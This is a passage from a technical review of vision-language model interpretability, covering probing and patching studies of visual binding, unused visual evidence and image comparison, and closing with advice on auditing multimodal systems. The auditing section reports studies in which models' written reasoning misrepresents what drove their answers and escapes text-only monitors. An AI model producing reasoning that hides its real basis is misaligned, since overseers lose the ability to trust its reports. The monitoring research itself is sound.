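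Their own method splits each layer's weight difference into components and learns how much of each to add, while penalising changes to the VLM's answers on ordinary photographs. It gained 1.8 to 2.4 points across three model sizes and left perception scores almost unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter model, learning one setting per component gained 2.0 points, whereas learning one setting per layer gained 0.5. That would make sense if reasoning and visual skills use different directions within the same layers. Huang and colleagues also did not change the encoder.

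In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) broke 1,409 visual questions into smaller steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising colours, arithmetic or inference. They then trained a probe on each attention head's output to detect which function the model was performing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes were more than 90% accurate for fewer than 7% of heads. Heads for inference were more common in higher layers, while those for maths appeared throughout.

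Suppressing the 10% of heads most associated with inference reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on inference steps to 1%, compared with 85% after suppressing the same number of random heads. Accuracy that low could mean the model had stopped producing sensible answers of any kind. However, suppressing the heads for one function hurt that function more than suppressing the heads for another did. The model also received the earlier steps and their answers as text, so many of the inference steps may have required little information from the image.

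### Questions that combine several visual judgements

Maths benchmarks mix visual reasoning with calculation and recalled facts. Xu and colleagues designed a purely visual question. The picture shows coloured shapes on both sides of a dividing line, some partly hidden, and the model has to identify which side has more red circles. To do this, it must complete the hidden shapes, bind colours to shapes, assign each object to a side and compare the two counts.

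The team tested the models on similar judgements one at a time and then on the composite question, first with direct answers and then with written reasoning.

| Model | Single judgements, direct | Composite, direct | Composite, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 58.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.4% | 66.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.5% | 52.0% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.2% | 57.5% | 54.5% |

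Guessing would give 31.3% on the single judgements and 50% on the composite question, so the direct composite answers are close to guesses. The pictures came in matched pairs with opposite answers, and Gemma-4-E4B got both pictures right in only 7% of pairs when answering directly. Given its overall accuracy of 52%, it must have given the same answer, "left" or "right", to both pictures in 90% of pairs. With reasoning, it got both right in 57%.

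Some of the direct failures are probably accumulated errors of perception rather than failures to combine judgements. The models recognised a single partly hidden shape only 73% to 81% of the time. At 80% per shape, a model that combined its judgements perfectly would still get four hidden shapes all right only 41% of the time.

The improvement with reasoning is about the clearest evidence available that an ordinary VLM combines visual judgements in its language backbone. The reasoning text comes after the image, so the causal mask prevents the visual tokens from changing while the model writes. Any gain from writing must therefore come from computation at text positions, where the model can attend to the same visual tokens again and keep track of what it has found. For Qwen3.5-9B, that computation raised accuracy from 66.5% to 94.0%.

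Xu and colleagues also tracked when the answer became available. They stopped the reasoning at several points, trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal state, and separately asked the model to answer immediately. Neither method was reliable across the four models before the reasoning began, but both were accurate in all four by its last token. A model stopped partway can use partial results it has already written, such as a count for the left side, so success in the second test does not mean that the answer exists in a single internal state. The probe result shows that the answer can be decoded from such a state, but the team did not test whether changing that state would change the answer.

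The answer was often available well before the model stopped writing. A small detector that predicts when the model is ready to answer cut average reasoning length by 79% on one standard benchmark and 75% on another, and accuracy rose by about 3 points on both.

Gemma-4-12B is the exception in the table. It reached the length limit without answering in 42% of its runs, which may explain its lower score. It is also the only one of the four models that Google DeepMind describes as having no separate vision encoder, but one model with so many unfinished runs is not enough evidence to attribute the lower score to that design.

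### Different routes for different questions

When a model answers without written reasoning, visual information can pass directly from the visual tokens to the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, or it can pass through the words of the question first. In the experiments by Salazar and colleagues described earlier, information about spatial relations passed through the words, while information for object recognition went directly to the last token.

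Which route a model uses also depends on the picture and the prompt. When asked whether an object was at the top, bottom, left or right of the picture, Qwen3-VL-4B always used the direct route if the picture showed a single coloured shape on a plain background. With photographs, its answer followed the states of the question's words 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that a cluttered scene forces the model to find the object first. Adding a list of possible answers to the prompt shifted object recognition towards the route through the words, even though accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question did not cause this shift.

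Qwen3-VL-4B normally reads an object's identity from the image, but its word states also contain the identity, and the model can often use them instead. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise but kept the word states that the model had computed from the real picture. The model still named the object correctly 82% of the time for photographs and every time for coloured shapes.

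This explains why studies that block attention have reached conflicting conclusions. Patching shows that the model uses the direct route from the image to the last token, but switches to the other route when the direct one is blocked. Preventing the last token from attending to the image therefore changed accuracy by less than 4 points on every task, which on its own could suggest that the direct route does nothing. Preventing the question's words from attending to the image lowered accuracy on photographs by 35 points for spatial relations and 18 for an object's position, but by only 3 for recognition.

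Salazar and colleagues suggest that visual tokens mainly supply attributes and that most of the combining happens at the word positions, which is close to the common assumption about VLMs. They leave open whether this combining counts as genuine reasoning. To answer a question such as "What colour is the shape left of the circle?", a model probably uses both routes, first identifying the shape at the word positions and then reading its colour from the image at the last token. That would agree with the patching results on rows of squares.

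### Prompts that change the visual tokens

Question-dependent work can also happen at visual token positions. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the prompt before the image so that the visual tokens could attend to it.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe was trained on an object's visual tokens to detect whether that object was the one being asked about. For "What shape is above the green square?", that is the object above the square. The probe performed at chance in the early layers of the backbone and best in the middle and late layers. When the prompt was empty or only described the objects, the probe stayed at chance in every layer. The encoder does not receive the prompt, so the backbone must have identified the object above the square and recorded the result in that object's visual tokens.

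To test whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues estimated it as the average difference between an object's tokens when the prompt asks about it and when it does not. They then added the mark to other objects or subtracted it:

- For a picture with one green shape and the question of how many shapes are green, marking a blue cross should change the answer from 1 to 2.
- For a question about the object left of a green circle, moving the mark from the object on the left to the one on the right should make the model describe the one on the right.

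The counting edits worked about 60% of the time and the spatial edits almost always, while random vectors of the same size did worse. Marks from one task mostly worked in the others, and marks from simple shapes also worked in photographs. These results meet the most demanding test of reasoning fairly well, because the model forms an intermediate result, "this object counts", and a later step uses it to count the marked objects or describe the marked one. The edits were heavy-handed, though, since the team applied them across 15 layers at once and chose the strength that worked best on separate examples.

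In later layers, asking the model to focus on shape also strengthened the shape information in each object's tokens, and asking it to focus on colour did the same for colour. When the researchers froze the tokens of the object in question so that later layers could not update them, the model became less confident in the right answer. Freezing blocks every kind of update, so this does not prove that the stronger features raise confidence.

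These results make the boundary between vision and language harder to draw. When the prompt comes before the image, part of the reasoning takes place in the section of the visual stream inside the language backbone. Few deployed systems will reason this way often, because the usual advice is to put the image first.

### When the backbone repairs image features

The language backbone can do some of the encoder's visual processing, even without a prompt to guide it. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala et al., 2025) tested this in several VLMs from the LLaVA family, all with the same CLIP encoder, using parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. A few patches of fur are hard to identify as an ear without the rest of the cat.

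They measured recognition with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector to find the words that it most resembles. For each part, they recorded the rank of the right word in the model's vocabulary and converted it to a score:

score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a word ranked first scores 1 and a word ranked eighth scores 0.8. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models averaged about 0.8.

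The researchers then prevented the patches of the ear from attending to the rest of the picture. Blocking this attention in the backbone alone hardly changed the scores, so the encoder normally supplies the context. Blocking it in both networks made the scores collapse. When it was blocked only in the encoder, the scores stayed much closer to normal because the backbone restored most of the missing context.

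How much the backbone could restore depended on which encoder layers were blocked. When the team blocked only the last 6 of CLIP's 24 layers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered completely, though it needed more backbone layers to do so. Models with smaller backbones did not fully recover. Blocking 18 layers gave about as poor a result as blocking all 24, so the encoder's middle layers do something the backbone cannot replace.

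In all these tests, the encoder still processed the rest of the cat normally. The cat's other patches could already contain "cat", so the backbone may only have had to copy that information to the ear, which is much easier than building up the whole animal from unconnected patches. The task also tests recognition rather than composition. The closest result for composition is that the backbone rebuilt the order of objects, but this also worked only in part.

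### What images teach a language model about binding

Training on images can also affect how a model handles text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that some VLMs do better on text-only tasks than the language models they came from. In one task, the model reads a list of who lives in which city and who likes which food, then has to say where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B, the language model it came from.

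To find out why, they trained a small transformer from scratch on a similar puzzle. The text lists coloured shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle", and then assigns an item to each shape. The question gives only a colour, so the model has to find the shape of that colour and then the item assigned to it. The training examples had up to eight shapes, and the model solved new examples of that size perfectly. On longer lists, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

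The team then continued training the same model on pictures of the shapes instead of the written list, using a frozen image encoder, and finally on a mixture of pictures and text. No example had more than eight shapes. Accuracy on the longer text-only lists rose to 69.5%.

Patching suggests that the model changed its method of binding after it was trained with images. When trained on text alone, it had relied on position, looking for "the item for the second shape in the list", but it now relied mainly on content, matching "red" to whatever shape was red. The researchers' explanation is that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its place in the sequence of image tokens is a poor guide. Matching by content also works better on long lists, which contain positions that the model never encountered in training.

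Images also expose the model to longer sequences, because each picture takes up many tokens. To control for this, the team added meaningless filler tokens to the text-only training. That alone raised accuracy to 57.5%, a gain nearly two thirds as large as the one from images, and the results varied too much for the remaining 12-point difference to be conclusive. The stronger comparison is between two models that were both trained with filler. The one also trained on images scored 83.6%.

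The same shift shows up in released models, though less clearly. In three generations of Qwen, the VLM relied more on content relative to position than the matching language model did. The difference was largest for Qwen3, which also had the largest gain on the task with names, cities and foods. Qwen2-VL averaged 30.8% on that task, against 30.6% for Qwen2. Developers also make other changes besides adding images when they turn a language model into a VLM, so the small transformer is better evidence that images themselves can change how a language model binds.

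## Visual evidence that is encoded but not used

Suppose a VLM answers "blue" when the shape left of the circle is a red square. The encoder may have failed to record the square's colour, the backbone may have picked the wrong shape, or the backbone may have found the right colour and still produced the wrong word. All three failures give the same answer, so a low score, including the low scores on composite questions, does not show which component failed. Researchers have tried to locate the failure by measuring how well they can read the right answer from each stage of the model.

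### Encoder readouts and VLM answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with their own encoders on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. They connected each of four encoders to the same language model. Training changed only the projector between them, so each encoder was the same inside the VLM as outside it.

In one task, the first picture has a dot on, for example, an animal's left leg, and a second picture of a different animal has four dots labelled A to D. The VLM has to choose the dot that marks the same part. To test the encoder without the language model, the researchers took the encoder's vector for the patch under the first dot and picked the labelled dot whose patch had the most similar vector. As a control, they gave the VLM the same questions with a blank picture. The table shows the results for DINOv2.

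| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | VLM | VLM, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
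| Find the different object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Seeing the image hardly helped the VLM, and on two tasks it did better with a blank image. The other three encoders also did far better alone than inside a VLM. Three widely used VLMs, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model, showed the same kind of drop.

The same readouts still worked on the visual tokens in most layers of the language model, so the information is not lost on the way. Adding learned vectors to the prompt barely helped, so awkward wording is not the main problem. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector with the same number of trainable weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model fails to use visual information that is easy to read out.

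However, the comparison favours the encoder. The readout is given the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, whereas the VLM has to find the dots, read their labels, interpret the question and produce a letter. These extra steps can greatly affect accuracy. *DepthLM* (ICLR 2026) fine-tuned VLMs to estimate distances using only text answers, and matched the accuracy of specialised vision models without changing the architecture. It found that one of two bottlenecks was the difficulty of referring to a particular pixel, which it addressed by marking the image. So, at least for depth, the gap that Fu and colleagues measured is not a fixed limit of the architecture.

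### When the probe does worse than the model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, ran a similar comparison with linear probes. The probes received the average of either all the encoder's patch vectors or the projector's output vectors. Probes trained on shuffled labels served as a control. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Projector probe | VLM's answer |
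|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds and bird species | 7% | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

Much of the gap in the first row may arise because LLaVA can represent the differences between dog breeds but has not learned their names. The probe was trained on labelled pictures to match features to breeds, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds.

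In the last row, LLaVA scored higher than the probe, with 63% accuracy on questions about arrangement. LLaVA can only learn about the picture from its encoder, and Vicuna, the language model it is built on, scored 25.6% on these questions without a picture. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA reached 74% with the same kind of encoder. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information about arrangement to support these scores, so Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that the encoder loses this information does not follow. The probe probably missed it because averaging the patches discards much of the information about where things were. In the experiments with three squares in a row, probes on individual visual tokens read the order almost perfectly.

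So a low probe score does not show that a component lacks the information, just as a wrong answer does not.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to count how often VLMs have representation failures, where the model's visual tokens lack the evidence needed for the right answer, and utilisation failures, where the tokens contain that evidence but the model does not use it successfully. Each question was about the colour, material or shape of one object in a photograph, such as "What is the color of the car?", and came with a list of options. The study covered 6,074 photographs and two VLMs, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

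The researchers read the visual tokens through the model's own vocabulary. They used the logit lens, the technique from the experiment on a cat's ear, to rank every word by how strongly each token supports it. For each visual token, they then computed

score = share of the competing words that rank below the right word

In an invented example, the colours have these ranks for a patch of the red square: green 7, red 12, blue 30, black 55 and yellow 200. Red ranks above three of its four competitors, so the score is 0.75. The score compares colours only with each other because a patch may support "square" or "paint" more strongly than any colour.

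Averaging the scores over the object's region gives one number per layer. A small classifier, trained on labelled photographs, predicts from these numbers whether evidence for the right colour is present. A second classifier checks for evidence of the object itself, and its most accurate version uses the attention from the object's name in the question to the object's region in the picture. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if both classifiers detect evidence. The best pair reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

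### Bounds on the share of unused evidence

The classifiers can find evidence that isn't there or miss evidence that is. To allow for this, Veikherman and colleagues ran them on two altered versions of each photograph. One has noise over the object, which weakens the evidence, and the other has everything except the object blurred, which strengthens it. Let p be the share of the model's errors in which the classifiers find evidence in the original photograph. Let p₋ be the share for the noisy version of the same photographs and p₊ the share for the blurred version. The true share of utilisation failures, μ, then satisfies

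1 − (1 − p) / (1 − p₋) ≤ μ ≤ p / p₊

In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors, and the classifiers find evidence in 80 of them. They find it in 50 when noise covers the object and in 85 when the background is blurred. The lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94.

The lower bound depends on the assumption that, when the evidence is truly missing, the classifiers output "no evidence" at least as often as they do for the noisy photographs, which is half the time in the example. They output "no evidence" for only 20 of the original errors. If more than 40 errors lacked evidence, they should have done so more than 20 times, so at least 60 errors must be utilisation failures. The upper bound depends on the assumption that the classifiers detect evidence that is truly present at least as often as they detect it in the blurred version.

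| Model | Estimated share of errors with unused evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 84.4% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 61.0% |

The pattern was similar for colour, material and shape. Even the lower bounds put most errors down to unused evidence.

However, the assumption behind them could fail. Patches of a banana might support "yellow" because the model associates bananas with yellow, even if it has not encoded this banana's colour. Noise over the banana also hides that it is a banana, so the classifiers could be wrong more often on the original photographs than their results on the noisy versions indicate.

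The labels may also inflate the result. To reduce the number of options, the researchers merged similar descriptions, so that beige counts as white, silver as grey and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown is marked wrong, while the classifier, trained on the same labels, may find evidence for white. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong, and a fair number of those errors could be disagreements about words.

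To check the diagnosis, the team increased every text token's attention to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifiers had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of failure, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so increasing attention to the right region evidently solves only part of the problem. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) also improved the accuracy of four families of VLMs without training, by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers attend to.

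A representation failure in this study may not come from the encoder, because the classifiers use visual tokens from inside the backbone. The encoder might supply the colour in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

For compositional reasoning, the main limit is that each question is about one attribute of one object, so it tests binding at most. Veikherman and colleagues note that detecting a cat and a dog does not establish that the cat is left of the dog, and their method would need new parts to handle relations. The percentages therefore apply to two 7-billion-parameter models on colour, material and shape, and may be quite different for comparisons.

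### Comparing two pictures

Questions about two pictures make it easier to find where in a model a comparison happens. Most open VLMs encode each picture separately, so only the language backbone can compare them. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, confirmed that Qwen3-VL-8B encodes pictures separately by changing the first picture and checking that the encoder's output for the second stayed the same. The backbone's causal mask narrows the location further, because the second picture's tokens can attend to the first picture's, but not the reverse.

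In each question, the first picture has one marked location and the second has four candidates, labelled A to D. There are three kinds of task. The squiggle task uses identical copies of drawn shapes in new positions, another uses two views of the same scene, and the third asks for the same part on different objects, such as two animals.

Zhang measured three accuracies for each, shown in order in the columns below. The first is the model's own accuracy. The second is the accuracy of a probe on the vector at the answer position, where the model is about to produce a letter. The third is the accuracy of a readout of the visual tokens at the relevant locations, which the experimenter supplies. The figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B, and guessing would give 25%.

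| Task | Model's answer | Probe at the answer position | Readout at known locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical squiggles | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| Same point in two views | 77% | 80% | 86% |
| Same part on different objects | 44% | 43% | 60% |

Information goes unused at two points. With squiggles, the backbone compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the model often gives another answer. The probe still led by 21 points after Zhang corrected for the model's preference for certain letters, so that doesn't explain the mismatch. With parts of different objects, the visual tokens contain information about the match, but it does not reach the answer position. The same two patterns appeared in InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

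An earlier explanation was that VLMs struggle to match things they have no words for. Zhang tested this by replacing the squiggles with shapes that have names, and the gap between probe and answer stayed almost the same. The named shapes also allowed a small test of composition. Qwen3-VL-8B could name the marked shape in the first picture and, when given a name, find the letter of that shape in the second. Based on its accuracy on the separate steps, it should have answered the whole question correctly about 82% of the time, but it managed only 63%, so combining the steps caused additional errors.

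### The heads that carry the comparison

To find where the comparison happens, Zhang looked for attention heads through which a candidate in the second picture attends to its match in the first. Zhang found 32 such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B, spread over many layers.

Blocking these heads is a crude test, because it also removes a lot of attention and can push the model's vectors outside their usual range. The vectors left that range on 49% of the squiggle questions in Qwen. On the rest, blocking lowered accuracy by only 3 points, compared with 17 points across all the squiggle questions. Zhang therefore kept the total attention to the first picture fixed and either spread it evenly or shuffled it among the tokens. Both changes disturb which parts the heads compare without switching the heads off.

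Disturbing these heads lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points on squiggles and by 15 to 32 points on two views of the same scene. Disturbing other sets of heads, including some that attend to the first picture about as much, never lowered it by more than 7 points. This is good evidence that the models use these heads to compare pictures.

On parts of different objects, the same disturbance lowered scores by at most about 3 points, so the heads contribute little to the models' answers there. Their attention patterns may explain why. In Qwen, the right candidate attended to the marked location ten times as much as the wrong ones did for squiggles, but only 1.3 times as much for parts of different objects. In the latter task, the wrong candidates mostly attended to the marked location too, apparently because the marker stood out. When Zhang drew identical markers at the wrong candidates' true matches,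 those candidates shifted their attention there.

Zhang then trained only the query and key weights of these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, on 2,000 questions about parts of different objects.

| Trained part | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Comparison heads | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% |
| All layers, similar number of parameters | 79.2% | 72.8% |

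Training the comparison heads alone added 28 and 25 points, but training randomly chosen heads added 25 and 23, so only 2 to 4 points of the gain depend on choosing the right heads. Training a component can therefore improve a model even if the problem was elsewhere, and this caution also applies to Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning of the backbone. Training the comparison heads also lowered InternVL's accuracy on squiggles from 53% to 37%.

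Transplanting attention patterns gives better evidence that the comparison heads matter for this task. Zhang copied only these heads' attention patterns from a model trained in all layers into the untrained model. This recovered 21% to 51% of the gain from training, depending on the model and training run, while copying the patterns of random heads recovered at most 7%. Training all layers evidently changes the comparison heads' attention in a useful way, though it also improves performance in other ways.

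### A decoded answer that the output ignores

In the squiggle results, a probe can read the right answer just before the model produces its answer letter. The signal may be too weak to affect the model's choice, and strengthening it might correct the model.

Zhang tested this by editing the vector h at the answer position, along the three directions that the probe uses to tell the four letters apart:

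h_new = h + (γ − 1) · P(h − m)

Here m is the average vector and P keeps only the part that lies along the probe's directions. Setting γ to 0 removes the signal, and setting it to 2 or 4 doubles or quadruples it. If the model used the signal, removing it should have lowered accuracy and strengthening it should have raised accuracy.

Neither edit changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points in either model. The result was the same on squiggles and on two views of a scene, and random edits of the same size had about as much effect. Shifting the vector along the probe's direction for a different letter did not work either.

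To check whether any edit at this layer could have worked, Zhang added the direction that the output layer uses for a letter the model had not chosen. At high strength, this switched the answer to that letter in 3% to 4% of squiggle questions and 10% to 19% of questions about two views, compared with at most 0.4% and 1.8% for random directions. The layer therefore responds to the right kind of edit, but only weakly, especially on squiggles, and the answer may largely be determined by that point.

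In the two-view task, the model answers 77% of questions correctly, and disturbing its comparison heads lowers accuracy by up to 32 points, so it clearly uses the comparison. Yet editing the decoded result at the answer position had no effect, which shows that the signal the probe found is not the one that produces the answer. The model may hold the information in several places or forms, and probing alone can't show which of them it uses to answer.

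*Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports a similar result for single images. In three VLMs, the middle layers encoded correct answers that the models did not give, but patching those layers did not make the models give them. The only causal effect it found came from one attention head in InternVL3, and that head did not encode the answer. The paper adds that finer-grained patching could reveal a causal role.

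Some decodable signals do affect the output. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* extracts directions for visual concepts from Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models and uses them to make a model describe a red flower as blue.

### What a good readout says about the encoder

These results limit what any probing experiment can show, including the recovery of binding information from DINOv2's patch vectors. A successful probe shows that a later component could obtain the information, but not that a VLM's backbone does. An intervention that changes the model's answer as predicted, such as mirroring the encoder's position code, is stronger evidence that the model uses the information.

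A good readout is also weak evidence that the encoder did any reasoning. In the squiggle task, Zhang's readout found the matching shape 100% of the time, and was already close to that at the encoder's output. But the encoder had processed the pictures separately, so the readout, rather than the encoder, compared them. The matching shapes were also identical down to the pixel, which made the comparison easy and meant that the readout mostly measured a property of the input.

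The same applies to Fu and colleagues' matching tasks. The encoder produced similar vectors for corresponding parts of two animals, even though their pixels may have little in common. The experimenters then used a similarity formula to compare the vectors and choose the answer. A VLM has to do that last step itself, so its failure does not mean that it lost an answer the encoder had already computed.

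Researchers can credit the encoder with a comparison only if the encoder's output already contains the result, so that the readout doesn't have to redo the comparison. The probes for spatial order come much closer to meeting this standard, because they could decode from a single visual token whether its square came first or last in the row.

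## Where to look when auditing a multimodal system

An audit tries to establish how a system reaches its answers and when it is likely to get them wrong. The easiest evidence to collect is the model's written answer and any chain of thought. This text does not show how the model groups patches, binds colours to shapes or records the order of objects, because those steps happen at image positions before the model writes anything. The written reasoning can also misrepresent what drove the answer.

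Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 VLMs in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. In one experiment, the picture contained everything needed to solve a maths problem, but a text hint pointing to a wrong answer still swayed the models. Models trained to reason step by step mentioned the hint more often, but their long explanations could also appear to rely on the picture while following the hint. Other models mentioned the hint less often, but their shorter explanations sometimes contradicted the picture, which a monitor could detect.

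The team also tracked the probability of each answer as the reasoning grew. Models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few steps. Later steps still made the reasoning-trained models more accurate on maths, so the written reasoning has some effect, but the step where the explanation reaches an answer may not be where the model decided on it.

Auditors have to decide what to measure. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) distinguishes monitorability (whether an observer can detect some property from the output) from faithfulness (whether the reasoning reflects how the model decided). Accuracy measures neither. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through steps that misdescribe the picture, or a wrong answer through steps that describe it correctly.

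### Reasoning steps made of images or image vectors

Some newer models add visual steps to their reasoning. In the simplest kind, the model requests a crop of the picture, receives it and goes on reasoning. A log that shows a model zooming in on a traffic light is not evidence that it used the crop. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) took two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and replaced the crops with parts of the picture that barely overlapped them. Accuracy hardly changed, whereas small mistakes inserted into the written steps lowered it much more. The models may not have needed the crops, since they still had the full picture, and the written mistakes may have had more effect because they can state a wrong finding outright.

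Latent visual reasoning models produce vectors instead of pictures. The model stops writing words, outputs perhaps six to twelve vectors, then resumes writing. These vectors have been trained to resemble the encoder's vectors for a helpful image. People can't read them directly, and in current models they seem to matter little. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by skipping the vectors or by replacing them with noise, zeros or the vectors for an unrelated picture. One of the models, LanteRn, scored 83% with its own vectors and 82% under each change. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave another model, Monet, the same vector at every latent position for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others.

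*Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) offers the explanation that even informative vectors may be unnecessary, because the model can still use the original picture when it answers. Viveiros and colleagues tested this by masking the relevant part of each picture and retraining LanteRn, so that only the latent vectors carried the missing information. The retrained model scored 75% with the right vectors and about 60% with the replacements. Another retrained version, tested on a puzzle about rotating shapes, learned to use good vectors but not to produce them. It scored 86% with vectors computed from a correct picture of the rotation, but only 33% with its own, where guessing would give 25%.

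An auditor needs to test whether the picture affects the vectors and whether the vectors affect the answer. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) tests the first. Its model's visual tokens mostly changed less when the picture was edited in ways that preserved the scene than when it was swapped for an unrelated one. The paper concludes that the model uses visual information while reasoning, but this test does not measure the effect on the answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests how changing the picture affects the answer. Its image edits changed the correct answer in 81% to 86% of pairs, but LVR, a latent reasoner, changed its prediction in only 6% to 13%.

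Generated pictures are easier to read, and some models depend on them. Lu, Tao and colleagues studied ThinkMorph, a model that draws a picture partway through its reasoning, in *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026). They kept the text before the picture fixed and changed only the picture. On grid mazes, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 24.2% without the drawing and to 27.3% when a copy of the input replaced it. On four other benchmarks, including jigsaws and charts, leaving out the drawing changed accuracy by at most 2 points. On a benchmark of small details, leaving it out raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%. Because the effect of the pictures varies by task, an auditor has to check each task separately.

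*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports a similar dependence in SenseNova-U1, a model that alternates text and pictures. Its score fell from 0.638 to 0.099 without the intermediate pictures, but only to 0.533 without the intermediate text. Contradictory text, such as "right" in place of "left", lowered it only to 0.530. Removing pictures from a model trained with them is a harsh test, and the tasks require a picture as the answer. Still, someone who monitored only this model's text would miss most of what the result depends on.

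Both the pictures a model generates and the accompanying text can mislead an auditor, even when the pictures are legible. Lu and colleagues found that 75.0% of Sora 2's maze videos passed the official test, which checks whether the moving object ends near the goal, but only 23.6% followed a valid route. In *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), the model that writes the training examples already has the answer and the intermediate pictures. It is told to withhold the answer until the last block and to write as if it were generating the pictures itself. A model trained on these examples therefore learns what working out an answer looks like from text by a model that did not have to work it out.

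### Tracing a red light reported as green

Veikherman and colleagues open their study of unused evidence with an illustration in which a VLM reports a red traffic light as green. Suppose an auditor has to find the cause of the same error on a real photograph, in an ordinary VLM that receives the picture before the question. The table lists, in order, the places to check.

| Place | Finding | Likely fault | First repair to try |
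|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Probes can't read "red" from the lamp's patches | The encoder lost the colour or never received it clearly | Higher resolution or a crop, then a better encoder |
| Projector output | "Red" is readable before the projector but not after | Projection or pooling removed it | Retrain the projector or keep more visual tokens |
| Visual tokens, layer by layer | "Red" is readable at this lamp, but the answer follows another light | The backbone selected the wrong light | Train on scenes with several lights |
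| Answer position | "Red" is readable at the lamp but never reaches this position | The backbone did not retrieve the colour | Train the backbone to use the lamp's tokens |
| Output | "Red" leads in late layers, but the model writes "green" | A late step or the answer format overrides it | Change the format or fine-tune the last steps |

The first thing to check is how large the lamp is after the system resizes the photograph. Gemma 3, for example, shrinks a picture to 896 by 896 pixels and gives the backbone 256 visual tokens, so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. A lamp 40 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to 9 pixels, about a sixth of the width of one token. If the model answers "red" when given a cropped photograph, the problem is probably resolution, though the crop may also have removed a second light.

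To test the encoder, the auditor needs many photographs of red and green lights, since a probe can't learn from one. Most traffic lights have red at the top and green at the bottom, so the probe might learn the position of the lit lamp rather than its colour. The auditor could use edited pictures with a green lamp at the top to tell which it has learned. If a linear probe fails, the auditor should also try one that can attend to several patches before attributing the failure to the encoder.

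The next step is to repeat the probe after the projector. In a model such as Qwen3-VL, the auditor also has to include the encoder features that reach the backbone by another route.

Inside the backbone, the auditor can apply Veikherman and colleagues' ranking of colour words to the lamp's tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the last layers, whereas evidence for materials was already strong early on. An auditor who finds a low score for "red" in a middle layer therefore still has reason to check later layers. If the photograph contains another light, the auditor can recolour it. If the answer changes with that colour, the model has probably selected the wrong light.

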